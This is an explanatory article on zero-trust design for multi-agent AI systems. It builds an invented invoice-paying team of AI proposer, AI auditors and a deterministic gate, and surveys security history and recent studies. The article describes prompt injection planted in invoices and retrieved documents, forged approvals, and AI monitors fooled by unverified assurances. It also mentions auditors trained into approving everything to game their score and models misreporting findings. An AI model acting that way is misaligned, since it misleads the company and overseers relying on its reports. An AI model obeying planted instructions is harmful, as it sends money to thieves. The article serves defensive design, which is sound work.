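# Zero-trust design of multi-agent systems: keeping integrity when no participant is assumed honest

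## Zero trust, auditors and gates: the basic ideas

Zero-trust design of multi-agent systems means building teams of AI models whose results stay reliable even when any member is mistaken, manipulated or dishonest. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as software, payments or messages, and a multi-agent system has several agents working on one task. Most agents today run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, give the usual reasons for combining models: each can specialise, the load is spread over many machines, and one model can check another's answer. They also warn that a single rogue model can corrupt the whole pipeline's decisions.

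Workers do the task. Auditors, usually AI models too, examine another participant's work and report on it. The gate is the program that decides whether a proposed action or result takes effect. It is ordinary software with no language model, so the same input always gives the same answer. This arrangement protects integrity, meaning that only permitted changes take effect and the records match what happened. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes one version for agents that run commands on a computer. This version has a planner, a policy gate, an executor that holds the privileges and an independent auditor. The agent cannot write to the gate, its policy file, the ledger or the auditor.

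### A team that pays invoices

The example used throughout is invented. A company has issued a purchase order for 4,000 dollars' worth of office chairs. Its records hold the order, a register of approved suppliers with a bank account for each, and a delivery note signed by a warehouse clerk. An invoice arrives by email. A worker, the proposer agent, reads it and drafts a payment, which is a short structured record that names the supplier, the account, the amount and the purchase order. Three auditor agents then read the invoice, the order and the draft, and each files a report with its reasons and a verdict of approve or reject. Only the gate holds the credential that the bank accepts, and it either releases the money or refuses.

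The obvious way to program this gate is to have it pay when two of the three auditors approve. This is better than relying on one auditor, whether a person or a model, which *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for spreading audits over many reviewers, calls a "single point of failure". But the count is reliable only if most of the auditors are honest, and one cause can mislead all three.

### Why honesty cannot be assumed

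Here, an honest participant is one that does the job it was given and reports the result correctly, so a mistake breaks the assumption of honesty just as fraud does.

Error is the mildest case. An auditor may misread a currency or overlook that the company paid the same invoice in March. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents exchange cryptographic proofs instead of assurances. It points out that a model's output varies between samples, and that a check that consists of asking a model has no parameter that bounds its error. A better model will err less often, but the operator still has no guaranteed error rate to plan around.

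An agent can also pick up instructions from the data it reads. A language model receives both its orders and its material as text, and does not reliably keep the two apart. Someone who can put text into an invoice can therefore address the software that reads it, for instance by falsely stating that the finance department has already approved the payment. This is called prompt injection. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* concludes that, in auditing, the same channel carries both the agent's assurance and the attack. In the example, all three auditors read the same invoice, so one planted sentence reaches all of them.

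Training can make a system's reports unreliable even if nobody attacks it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score outputs and adjust the model to produce more of what scores well. The score is a stand-in for what they want, so a model can learn to raise it without doing the work. If the company scores its auditors on how often their verdicts match the final outcome, and 99 invoices in 100 are genuine, an auditor can score 99 percent by approving everything without checking any delivery notes.

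The last risks are deliberate deception and capture. A model may misreport its own findings to serve some goal, and a person who controls the model, its instructions or its account may use it for their own ends. Human organisations face the same problem. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, describes Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker with access to the passwords of credit bureaus' clients, to whom a crime ring offered 60 dollars for every credit report. The thefts continued for two years after he left the job and exposed about 30,000 people. Another of his cases, closer to the invoice team, is Cynthia Whitehead, who used the access her job gave her to reactivate more than a dozen former employees in her company's payroll system and collect their wages, about 300,000 dollars over three years.

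A designer rarely knows which of these causes is at work, and the cause makes no difference to the gate, because a careless auditor and a bribed one can submit identical wrong approvals. Zero-trust design therefore plans for the hostile case, since a rule that holds no matter what an auditor reports also holds when the auditor is careless.

### From the reference monitor to zero trust

Computer security experts were already planning for dishonest insiders more than fifty years ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's assessment of the plan. Earlier designers had expected accidents, but the panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access to the system, whom defences against outsiders would not stop. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism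 that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data, program or device against a list of what the program's user may do.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, the system invokes it every time, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study then assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against them. Most of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks, which broke the second requirement. With its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which broke the third. The study's passage on networks could also describe today's agent teams. Computers accepted each other's messages as valid on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one node might compromise the whole network.

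Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), two of which matter most here. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, and that designers are sceptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse access, which people quickly notice, whereas a faulty mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Levchenko (2017) still taught this argument from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

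Both works dealt mainly with who may access what. Paying invoices also requires keeping the books correct, a problem that David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney took up in April 1987. According to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST after a meeting that October, they argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected the integrity that commerce requires. The Clark–Wilson model requires separation of duties, so that no one person can complete a transaction alone; well-formed transactions, so that people change data only through procedures that keep it consistent; and an audit trail. A company separates duties when it has one employee order goods, a second confirm delivery and a third pay.

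Stephen Marsh used the term "zero trust" in a 1994 doctoral thesis, and Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later brought it to the industry. Companies had put their defences at the edge of the network and trusted whatever was inside. Kindervag proposed treating all network traffic as untrusted, whatever its source, and changed the slogan "trust but verify" to "verify and never trust". In August 2020, NIST turned the idea into guidance in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). In this design, a policy decision point decides whether to allow each request for a resource, and a policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection. Whatever lies beyond them is an "implicit trust zone", which NIST compares to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint is trusted. The aim is to make this zone as small as possible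 by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource. *SoK*, Ruohonen's (2024) review of 148 papers on safe defaults, counts zero-trust principles among the later additions to the 1975 list of security design principles.

### From access to content

All of this concerns access, meaning whether a given subject may reach a given resource at a given moment. The proposer in the invoice team passes that test because it has a valid credential and drafting payments is its job. But an identity check cannot determine whether the company should make the payment the proposer drafted.

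Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, describe a dangerous case they call the "hijacked authorized agent". They studied agents on supercomputing clusters, where an attacker can leave instructions in a shared data file. An agent that reads them still has its user's credentials and accesses only what the user may access, so it passes both authentication and authorization. They conclude that agents need identity-based zero trust but that it isn't sufficient. Their system compares an agent's actions with a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. Those constraints alone caught 75 percent of the attacks in their tests, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100 percent. Such a profile limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it could still allow a payment to the wrong account through the usual tool.

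Other designers put the check on the proposed action itself. *Trident* (2026) brings back the reference monitor of 1972: fixed code checks every output of the system's three language models before anything happens. Only one of the models reads raw untrusted data, and it has no tools and no influence over the policy. (Another of the three writes that policy, so a model's judgement still enters there.)

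Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured how well an independent check works when the reviewer is compromised. Their pipeline had a Validator that approved tasks and an Executor that carried them out on a database of email records. In one attack, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals, and ran 60 tasks, 24 of them forbidden, three times. Without further protection, every forbidden task ran. They then made the Executor require a signed, single-use token for each task and check for itself whether the policy permitted the action. No forbidden task ran, even though the Validator was still compromised. The researchers wrote both the policy and the tasks, so the result shows that this kind of check enforces the rule it is given, but not whether a company could write an equally good rule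 for messier work.

A deterministic program can still depend on the honesty of the agents that supply its inputs. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), a design for access control, has several agents score each request, and a deterministic formula combines the scores, weighting each by the agent's stated confidence. As a safeguard, a refusal from any core agent overrides the formula. But if attackers control enough agents that no core agent refuses, they can supply high scores with high confidence, and the formula will grant access.

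Zero-trust design, as used here, rules that out by treating auditors' outputs as untrusted input and having the gate compute its decision from structural properties only.

### Structural and semantic properties

A property is structural if a fixed program can decide whether it holds from records and evidence, without relying on anyone's judgement. A semantic property depends on meaning or on facts outside the records. The invoice team example includes three pairs of structural and semantic properties.

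| Structural: the gate can compute it | Semantic: the gate cannot |
|---|---|
| The amount in the draft is no more than what remains unpaid on the 4,000-dollar order. | The company owes this money. |
| The account in the draft is the one in the supplier register. | The account belongs to the supplier. |
| A registered auditor's key signed a report on exactly this draft. | The auditor's verdict is right. |

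Each property on the left is evidence for the one beside it, but doesn't prove it. A matching account number is good evidence that the money will reach the supplier, unless somebody has altered the register. In that case, the gate can correctly report a match even though the money won't reach the supplier. The register and anyone allowed to edit it therefore belong to the trusted base, the set of components and people whose failure could make the gate pass something it should refuse. The trusted base in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) has four members, none of which is an agent.

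The third pair is the easiest to confuse, because a valid signature looks like an endorsement of the message it is attached to. Safin and colleagues tested this by giving their attacker the signing key. With the token as the only defence, the pipeline did no better than with no defence. The policy lookup alone stopped everything that the token and the lookup stopped together. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". A signature ties a message to a key, and whoever holds the key can sign anything. They did not object to signatures themselves, which still keep out a forger who lacks the key.

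Existing systems already split their checks this way. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), an auditor examines the trail agents leave when they pass on a task. The auditor's cryptographic part confirms that every participant belongs to the agreed group and that the agent that received each message also sent the next one. Anyone with access to the system can repeat these checks on their own machine. A language model reads a summary of the trail only after the checks pass, and then names one agent as malicious. Its answer presupposes that an attack has occurred, so it can direct an investigation but is a poor basis for releasing or refusing money.

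Auditors still have plenty to do under this principle. An auditor that suspects a duplicate invoice can find the earlier payment and attach the record. The gate can then run a structural check by comparing the invoice numbers itself, so it doesn't have to trust the auditor.

### Safety, liveness and failing closed

A gate should provide both safety, meaning that nothing forbidden takes effect, and liveness, meaning that permitted work eventually does. A gate that refuses every payment is perfectly safe but lacks liveness, because it also blocks the permitted payment to the supplier of the chairs.

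Safin and colleagues report both the share of forbidden tasks that were executed and the share of legitimate tasks that were completed. A builder needs both figures because an attacker who cannot steal from the invoice team may still be able to stop it from paying its suppliers. Their second attack shows this. They planted a fake approval in a document that one agent retrieved and the Validator then read in summary. No forbidden task ran, with or without the token and policy checks. But the Validator treated the planted approval as suspicious and began rejecting legitimate tasks too, 49 percent of them even with those checks in place.

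When safety and liveness conflict, zero-trust design puts safety first. It fails closed, which means it refuses whenever evidence is missing, malformed or inconclusive. If the delivery note for the chairs is missing, or the amount isn't a number, the gate blocks the payment. Refusing is safer because the proposer can resubmit a refused payment with the missing note, while money sent to a thief may be gone for good. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* applies the rule to people too. When an action needs a person's approval, silence counts as rejection, and the system also refuses if there is no channel for a person to answer.

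Failing closed burdens honest users, and a team whose gate refuses half of all good invoices will soon look for a way round it. AI models can reduce these refusals without weakening the gate. Safin and colleagues added an Observer, one more call to the same language model, which removed fabricated approvals from the text before the Validator saw it. The share of legitimate tasks that completed rose from 51 to 93 percent. With the Observer in place, the Validator wrongly approved 4 percent of the forbidden tasks, up from none, but the token and policy checks stopped all of them.

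## Deciding what must be trusted, and why auditors are left off the list

The first step in designing such a system is to list the components in its trusted base. The designer assumes each component in turn behaves as badly as it can, then asks which wrong payments would go out and what would stop them. The component goes on the list unless a check outside it would stop every such payment.

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) includes a table of this kind, listing each component, its trust status and the consequence of its failure. In the system it describes, a machine-learning model proposes access decisions, and a small fixed program, the shield, refuses any request on a list of forbidden ones. The model is untrusted because the shield blocks forbidden requests whatever the model proposes, whereas a faulty shield could grant anything.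 The table below applies the same method to the invoice team.

| Component | What its dishonesty could let through | What stops it | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | A draft with the wrong account, too high an amount or an invoice already paid | The gate compares every draft with the records | No |
| Auditors | An approval of any such draft | The gate makes the same comparisons whatever the auditors report | No |
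| Gate code | Any payment | Nothing while it runs; only review and testing beforehand | Yes |
| Record keeper | A second payment of an invoice, after it deletes the record of the first | Signatures prevent forged entries; a copy kept elsewhere reveals deletions | Yes, for missing entries |
| Signing keys | Payment for chairs that never arrived, if a thief signs the delivery note | A limit on what each key may sign | Yes, within that limit |
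| Supplier register | Payment to a thief's account listed as the supplier's | A second person confirms each change of account | Yes |
| Authors of the rules | Any payment that the rules fail to forbid | Review by somebody else | Yes |
| Hardware | Any payment, if the machine alters the gate or its result | Nothing that the gate can check | Yes |

Whether a component must be trusted depends on how the gate uses it. In Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's table, the audit log only records, so its failure can hide an emergency access but cannot grant one. The invoice gate looks up earlier payments in its record before it releases a new one, so a missing entry can lead directly to a double payment. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a core program that runs agents and logs their actions. Its log is part of the trusted base too, along with the code that checks actions, the processor and the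 storage. Every AI agent is outside that base.

A designer can also limit what a trusted component can do. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for checking the packages of instructions that agents load, gives each signer a maximum clearance and rejects anything signed above that level. The system locks its list of signers before it reads any outside input. In the invoice team, the warehouse clerk's key could then sign delivery notes but not changes to the supplier register, and text planted in an invoice could not add a key.

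The people who write the rules are easy to forget when deciding what must be trusted, because they usually finish their work before the system starts. Even a flawless gate will enforce a mistaken rule, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that hand-written lists of forbidden requests often contain mistakes. Replacing the AI auditors with ordinary programs does not help either. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a scheme for grading how independent auditors are, points out that such a program shares no model with the agent it audits. But if both read the records through the same connection, the program inherits that connection's faults, and its author may have made the same mistake as the person who configured the agent.

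### Why the list is never empty

Adding a check can take something off the list of what must be trusted, but the check has its own dependencies. Suppose the company doubts its supplier register and asks the supplier's bank to confirm the account holder's name before every payment. A thief can no longer steal just by altering the register, but the gate now depends on the bank's answer and the connection that carries it. The company gains if these are harder to corrupt than the register.

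Every check also depends on the system that runs it, as Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had altered a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. When his version compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a compiler. He then described compiling this version, installing it and deleting both alterations from the source. After that, the compiler continues to produce corrupt compilers and login programs from source code that shows no trace of the alterations.

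So people can read every line of the gate's code and still not know what its compiler did with it. Thompson added that he could have put the bug in a lower layer, even the processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. He concluded that you can't trust code you didn't create entirely yourself, a rule no company that buys its computers can follow. But a company can make sure that one corrupt tool is not enough to defeat its checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write small programs that check the answers of much larger programs. For most kinds of answer, the system has two checkers that rely on different compilers, so a fault in one compiler affects only one checker.

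*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial institution that has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model, but wants to keep the model secret. The institution supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The auditor no longer needs to believe the institution, but Scaramuzza and colleagues write that the method "relocates" trust rather than eliminating it. The auditor now relies on the soundness of the cryptography, the mechanism that ties the proof to particular files, the proof software, the computer that runs it and, for some types of proof, whoever generated the initial parameters. The auditor doesn't have to trust the file storage, because a cryptographic fingerprint reveals any change to the files.

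The proof covers only the model whose fingerprint the institution submitted, so a dishonest institution could use a different model for its customers. The invoice team's gate has the same weakness, since the code that reviewers approved may not be the code that is running. The company must therefore also trust whoever installs the gate, unless it adds a mechanism that confirms which program is running, in which case it must trust that mechanism.

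Some researchers conclude that zero trust is unattainable. According to SoS-VO's *Zero Trust in Zero Trust*, Virgil Gligor of Carnegie Mellon University argues that it would require proving every security property of a corporate network with absolute certainty. Dumitrescu and Pouwelse (2025), in *TrustZero*, report a similar argument that when nobody can fully inspect a device's inner workings, tests can make hidden malware improbable but cannot rule it out. A design therefore cannot eliminate trust entirely. But these arguments give no reason to prefer a long list of what must be trusted to a short one, and a designer can still aim for a list that people can examine.

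Philipp writes that "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it", and shows how short the list of trusted components can get and what tends to stay on it. The AI agents are off the list, and so are the large programs whose answers are checked. A manifest names what is still trusted, mainly proof-checking software, compilers, programs that read input files, and the specifications. When Philipp tested the system's controls with planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary tools that policed the agents' work let defects through in six places. One of these tools stopped agents from changing an approved specification in an editor, but not with a typed command. A trust table that lists the gate should therefore also list whatever keeps the agents from editing the gate and its rules.

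### How AI auditors fail

Trusting the auditors would be reasonable if they reliably checked what others told them. Three studies from 2026 measured whether they do.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, with one agent at each step. In half the runs, a defect (either a missing document or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures) entered at one of the first five steps. Each agent filed a report on its step and, if it suspected a defect, named the step where it thought the defect had started. A model different from those behind the agents then audited the run.

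In one test, Arslan told the auditor that there might be no defect. The auditor accused nobody in the 7,996 clean runs where every agent had stayed silent, but a perfect auditor would have done the same. It did worse in clean runs where an agent had raised a false alarm. With agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, it named an innocent party in 62.6 percent of these runs, but named anyone at all in only 40.4 percent of the runs that had a defect. With GPT-4.1 Mini agents, the figures were 34.4 and 40.5 percent. The comparison is not quite even, because Arslan picked the clean runs for their false alarms and sampled the defective ones at random. The Claude agents also produced only 281 clean runs with a false alarm. Still, an auditor that accuses innocent parties this often after a false alarm is mostly repeating the alarm.

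Arslan also asked the auditor to find the step where a known defect had entered. In 59.5 percent of the runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, no agent had suggested the right step. Working from the agents' reports, the auditor found it in 4.1 percent of those runs, compared with 20 percent for a random guess. Working from the original documents, the same auditor found it in 60.3 percent, so the model was capable of the task and its failures came from relying on the reports. To find out why, Arslan deleted only the clause that named the suspected step and left the observations in place, which raised accuracy from 4.1 to 45.2 percent. But where the agents had suggested the right step, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent.

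Stronger auditors had the same weakness. When the agents' suggestions were wrong, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the right step in 5 to 46 percent of runs, depending on the auditor and the agents. Deleting the clause helped in all four combinations. For the invoice team, this suggests giving each auditor the original invoice, order and delivery note, and withholding the conclusions of the proposer and other auditors, at least where those conclusions are often wrong.

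Giving an auditor the original material doesn't help if the auditor stops examining it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge whether C and C++ functions contained a security flaw. The models saw the whole function and, in most conditions, notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, each a flawed version and its repair, and eleven model configurations, with 16,572 audits in total. Some of the notes were true, while others were fabricated to claim that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

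Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never did significant harm and sometimes improved the result, because the model searched for the check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed the note in 80 percent of its answers to false alarms but only 28 percent of its answers to false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms.

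Arslan's auditor, by contrast, repeated false alarms, probably because it had little beyond the reports, while Liu and Gao's auditors could check the code. In either case, an attacker who wants a bad invoice approved would do best to reassure the auditor. A statement that the bank details match the register, for example, gives the auditor a reason not to check.

Telling the auditor to be careful did not work reliably. Liu and Gao found an instruction that presented each assurance as a claim still to be verified, and it raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points. On a fresh set of functions, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Checking every claim in a separate step and then showing the auditor which ones had failed worked better. This method raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54 to 66 percent on functions it had not seen before. A second model's gain was half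 as large and not statistically significant.

The third study tests what happens when a claim reaches the auditor without its source or a warning that it is unverified. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave eleven models the role of a monitor that approves or refuses a proposed action. The 40 risky actions, such as approving a vendor's $9,800 invoice that had no matching purchase order, were acceptable only with proper authorization. In one version, a note attributed the claim of authorization to a planning agent and labelled it "unverified". In another, the note stated only that the action was authorized. Removing the attribution and the label raised approvals from 5 to 60 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. Several other models approved most of the actions even with the label.

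This can happen without an attacker. Hu built a pipeline in which one model summarised the proposer's message, another shortened the summary for storage, and a third made the decision. With the label intact, the three deciding models Hu tested approved at most 5 percent of the risky actions, but they also refused between 47 and 100 percent of harmless requests, so the label did not help them reliably separate risky actions from harmless requests. After the summarising and shortening removed the label, they approved between 57 and 81 percent of the risky actions and refused no harmless requests.

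Hu also instructed the monitors to accept only verified authorizations, which fixed some models but left others exposed or made them refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, which the monitor reads directly before it approves anything. Hu has not built such a system, and another test in the study shows how it could fail. When a structured status field passed through a summarising model, one model preserved the status in 10 percent of cases and another in 85 to 88 percent. The field must therefore reach the monitor without a language model rewriting it. In the invoice team, the gate would fetch the status from the original record and treat a claim with no status as unverified.

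All three studies used constructed cases, and newer models have overtaken most of those they tested. Better auditors will probably make fewer of these mistakes, although removing the misleading clause helped GPT-5 less than it helped Arslan's weaker main auditor. An average error rate is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because attackers can try different wordings until one works, and auditors that share a model may all be misled by the same one.

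### Using what auditors find

A good argument against ignoring AI auditors is that they find errors of meaning that no fixed rule covers. Suppose an invoice has the right order number, amount and account, but charges for "workplace consulting" instead of chairs. The invoice passes all the gate's comparisons, but a model that reads it will probably notice the mismatch. The studies contain evidence of this ability, such as the 60.3 percent that Arslan's auditor achieved from original documents.

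An experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* shows that an auditor can notice missing evidence and still be persuaded to overlook it. The 150 cases concerned purchasing, access exceptions and disclosures about AI models, and each lacked some of the evidence that the policy required. The auditor often noticed the gap at once. In most versions, the audited agent could then explain itself. In 12 percent of cases, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant without new evidence from the agent. A reminder to stay independent and stick to the evidence reduced this to 4 percent. In the 25 cases where the agent could not reply, the auditor never wrongly declared it compliant.

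One possible rule is that an objection stands until the agent supplies acceptable evidence, or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. Strange Loop Canon warns that a rule this strict would defeat many of the benefits of an AI auditor, because the rule's designers would have to foresee every situation, and sometimes a new explanation of the same facts is a good reason to change one's mind. This criticism is serious if the auditor's verdict decides the matter, but much weaker if auditors can reason and reconsider freely and their findings can never cause the gate to release money.

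*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes a gate with this property for agents that work with images as well as text. The gate allows an action only if every statement the action depends on has matching evidence with a high enough trust label. Lowering a label therefore can't make the gate allow an action it would otherwise have refused, so an auditor that can only lower labels can stop a payment but cannot cause one. The proof covers the gate in the abstract and does not establish that the programs assigning the labels are reliable.

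In the invoice team, an auditor's objection to the consulting charge would make the gate hold the payment and send it to an employee in the accounts department. The employee could release the payment only if it also passed all the gate's own checks. Even if the employee were careless, the company would be no worse off than if it had no auditors. However, a dishonest or overcautious auditor could delay every payment. The company can watch for this by recording how many of each auditor's objections turn out to be justified.

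Findings can also improve the rules. In Philipp's system, AI reviewers look for counterexamples, which are inputs that a specification or program would handle wrongly, and each one becomes a test case that the software must reject from then on. These reviews found faults that the original agents' tests had missed. Such a test remains useful even if the reviewer that suggested it is generally unreliable. Similarly, the consulting invoice might lead the company to require item codes on its orders and invoices. Once a person had written and approved that rule, the gate would compare the codes on every later invoice, even if all three auditors approved it.

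## Choosing what the gate may read

Auditors may hold up a payment, but their approval must not release one that breaks the rules. A programmer can check the gate's code against a single formal condition that expresses this requirement.

Let r stand for the records that the runtime, the ordinary software that runs the agents, keeps and that no agent can edit. For the invoice team, r holds the order, the supplier register, the signed delivery note, the list of earlier payments and an exact copy of the proposer's draft. Let a stand for everything the auditors produce, including verdicts, reasons and scores. The structural test S(r) is true if the records satisfy every rule for paying. The gate's decision G(r, a) may depend on both r and a, as long as it meets this condition:

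> For every r and every a: if G(r, a) = allow, then S(r) is true.

"Every a" covers forged reports, reports that a planted instruction produced, and three auditors that all help the same thief.

No auditor can then cause a payment that fails S. Suppose a payment goes out. Only the gate can release money, so it returned "allow" for some records r and auditor outputs a. By the condition, S(r) is true, so the payment passes the structural test. The proof assumes nothing about a, so it holds whatever the auditors wrote and whether or not they were honest.

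The proof assumes that the system around the gate offers no other route to the bank, prevents the auditors from editing r, and sends the money where the checked draft says. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) builds similar requirements into its definition of an authorization function, under which no action runs without an "allow". *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that only the gate can turn a proposed action into an executable call, and that the permission covers only that action. The invoice gate should therefore write the bank instruction itself, from the draft it has checked. If it only gave the proposer permission to pay, the proposer could change the account number first.

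Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the same guarantee for agents in general. If a gate is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action before it runs, no sequence of model outputs can make it execute an action that its policy denies. They limit the claim to authorization. A model may still suggest something harmful, and a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful message.

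### Gates that break the condition

If the gate pays whenever two of three auditors approve, two false approvals are enough to release a payment to any account. Combining the structural test and the auditors' opinions into a single score can fail too, though the flaw is harder to see. Suppose a draft earns 0.4 for passing the structural test and up to 0.2 from each of the three auditors, and the gate pays at 0.6 or more. A draft with a thief's account number earns nothing from the structural test, but three full approvals bring its score to 0.6, and the gate pays.

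*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) gives the exact condition for this failure. A weighted sum can let through an action that one check has rejected if and only if the remaining checks can reach the threshold by themselves. A threshold of 0.7 would protect the structural test in the example, but adding a fourth auditor with a weight of 0.2 would remove that protection even if the test stayed the same. Besanson also tried 264 combinations of weights and thresholds for three checks with five possible responses each. At least one check held the action back in 98 of the 125 possible sets of responses. The worst combination let the action through in 48 of those 98 sets, while always following the strictest response let it through in none.

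Scores are still useful for choosing among payments that have all passed the test, for instance to decide which supplier the company pays first. A gate that meets the condition approves a payment exactly when S(r) is true and nothing else holds the payment back. The auditors can influence only the second part. Adding another check can make the gate stricter but never more permissive.

The condition applies in one direction only, so a gate may refuse payments that a careful person would allow. *ZeroGate* (2026), which reuses earlier approvals to save time, has the same limit. Every admission needs a justification, but the gate need not admit everything a fresh reviewer would accept.

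Some of these refusals, or some wrong payments, are unavoidable. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that if two situations look the same to a guard and only one is acceptable, the guard cannot accept every acceptable case and refuse every unacceptable one. If the warehouse clerk signs for twenty boxes without opening them, the records are identical whether the boxes hold chairs or bricks, so the gate must pay in both cases or refuse in both.

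### A gate for the invoice team

The gate for the chairs is short enough to write out in full:

```
decide(draft, records, objections):
    order    = the order that the draft names
    supplier = the register's entry for the supplier on that order
    balance  = order total minus payments already released on it

    refuse if any of these is missing or malformed
    refuse if the draft names a different supplier
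    refuse if balance is zero                       # order unpaid
    refuse if draft amount <= 0 or > balance        # within the order
    refuse if draft account != supplier account     # matches register
    refuse if no delivery note for this order
              carries the clerk's valid signature   # goods received
    refuse if any auditor's signed report on
              this exact draft is missing           # reports present
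    refuse or hold if the rule on objections requires it

    record the payment and release it
```

The last check before the objections is only whether the reports exist. The runtime records that a report with a valid signature has arrived, and the gate reads that record. This stops a dishonest proposer from getting a payment through before an auditor has had the chance to object. It also lets an auditor block a payment by filing nothing, but the record shows which report is missing, so the company can bring in a standby auditor.

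The gate compares the draft with the order and never reads the invoice. Text planted in the invoice therefore cannot reach the gate, but the gate also cannot check whether the draft matches the invoice. If the supplier bills 3,200 dollars and the proposer drafts a payment of 4,000, every check passes. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a payment gate with the same property in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*. Their gate checks that the amount lies within the authorized order plus a tolerance, and they point out that this limits the payment without certifying the invoiced figure.

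Their gate is stricter about the account. It pays only if the company approved the account when it took on the supplier and the bank confirms that the account belongs to the named payee. Otherwise it passes the case to a person. Pandey and colleagues prove that any safe gate needs such a trusted source. If an account number appears only on an invoice, the gate cannot tell whether the supplier or a thief wrote it, so a gate that would pay the supplier would also pay the thief.

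Pandey and colleagues tested five models, each in 80 simulated payments that drew on five documents. In 54 of the 80 payments, an attacker had planted an instruction in one document. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every time, but the other four models followed the instruction every time. An agent that acted on those four models' proposals made the wrong payment in 72 to 100 percent of the attacks. Their gate allowed no wrong payment with any model and held back at most 4 percent of the payments without a planted instruction. Part of that protection came from comparing several independent documents, which the chair gate does not do. Pandey and colleagues have not tested their gate against an attacker who adapts to a live model.

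They also removed the gate's safeguards one at a time. Without the list of approved accounts, a thief could succeed with an account opened in a matching name. Without a fixed transaction number, an attacker could combine an amount from one transaction with evidence from another. This is why the chair gate looks up the balance and the delivery note under the same order number.

Timing also matters. If two drafts for the chairs reach two copies of the gate at the same moment, each copy finds 4,000 dollars unpaid and approves its draft, so the company pays 8,000. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One wants to spend 45,000 and the other 60,000, so either plan fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it.

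Sterling solves this by letting agents only propose changes, while a single program that sees the whole state checks each proposal against a list of rules. Sterling proves that no sequence of proposals can then break a rule, whether the proposals come from error, prompt injection or deliberate attack. For the chairs, one gate must check every draft and record each payment before it checks the next draft.

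Correcting a draft also makes earlier checks out of date. In Besanson's system, one check can replace a faulty unit cost with a trusted figure, which changes the value of the order and may push it over a spending limit it met before. Every check therefore has to run again on the corrected version. If an auditor in the invoice team spots a missing delivery charge and the proposer raises the amount, the new draft has to go through the whole gate again, with new reports from the auditors.

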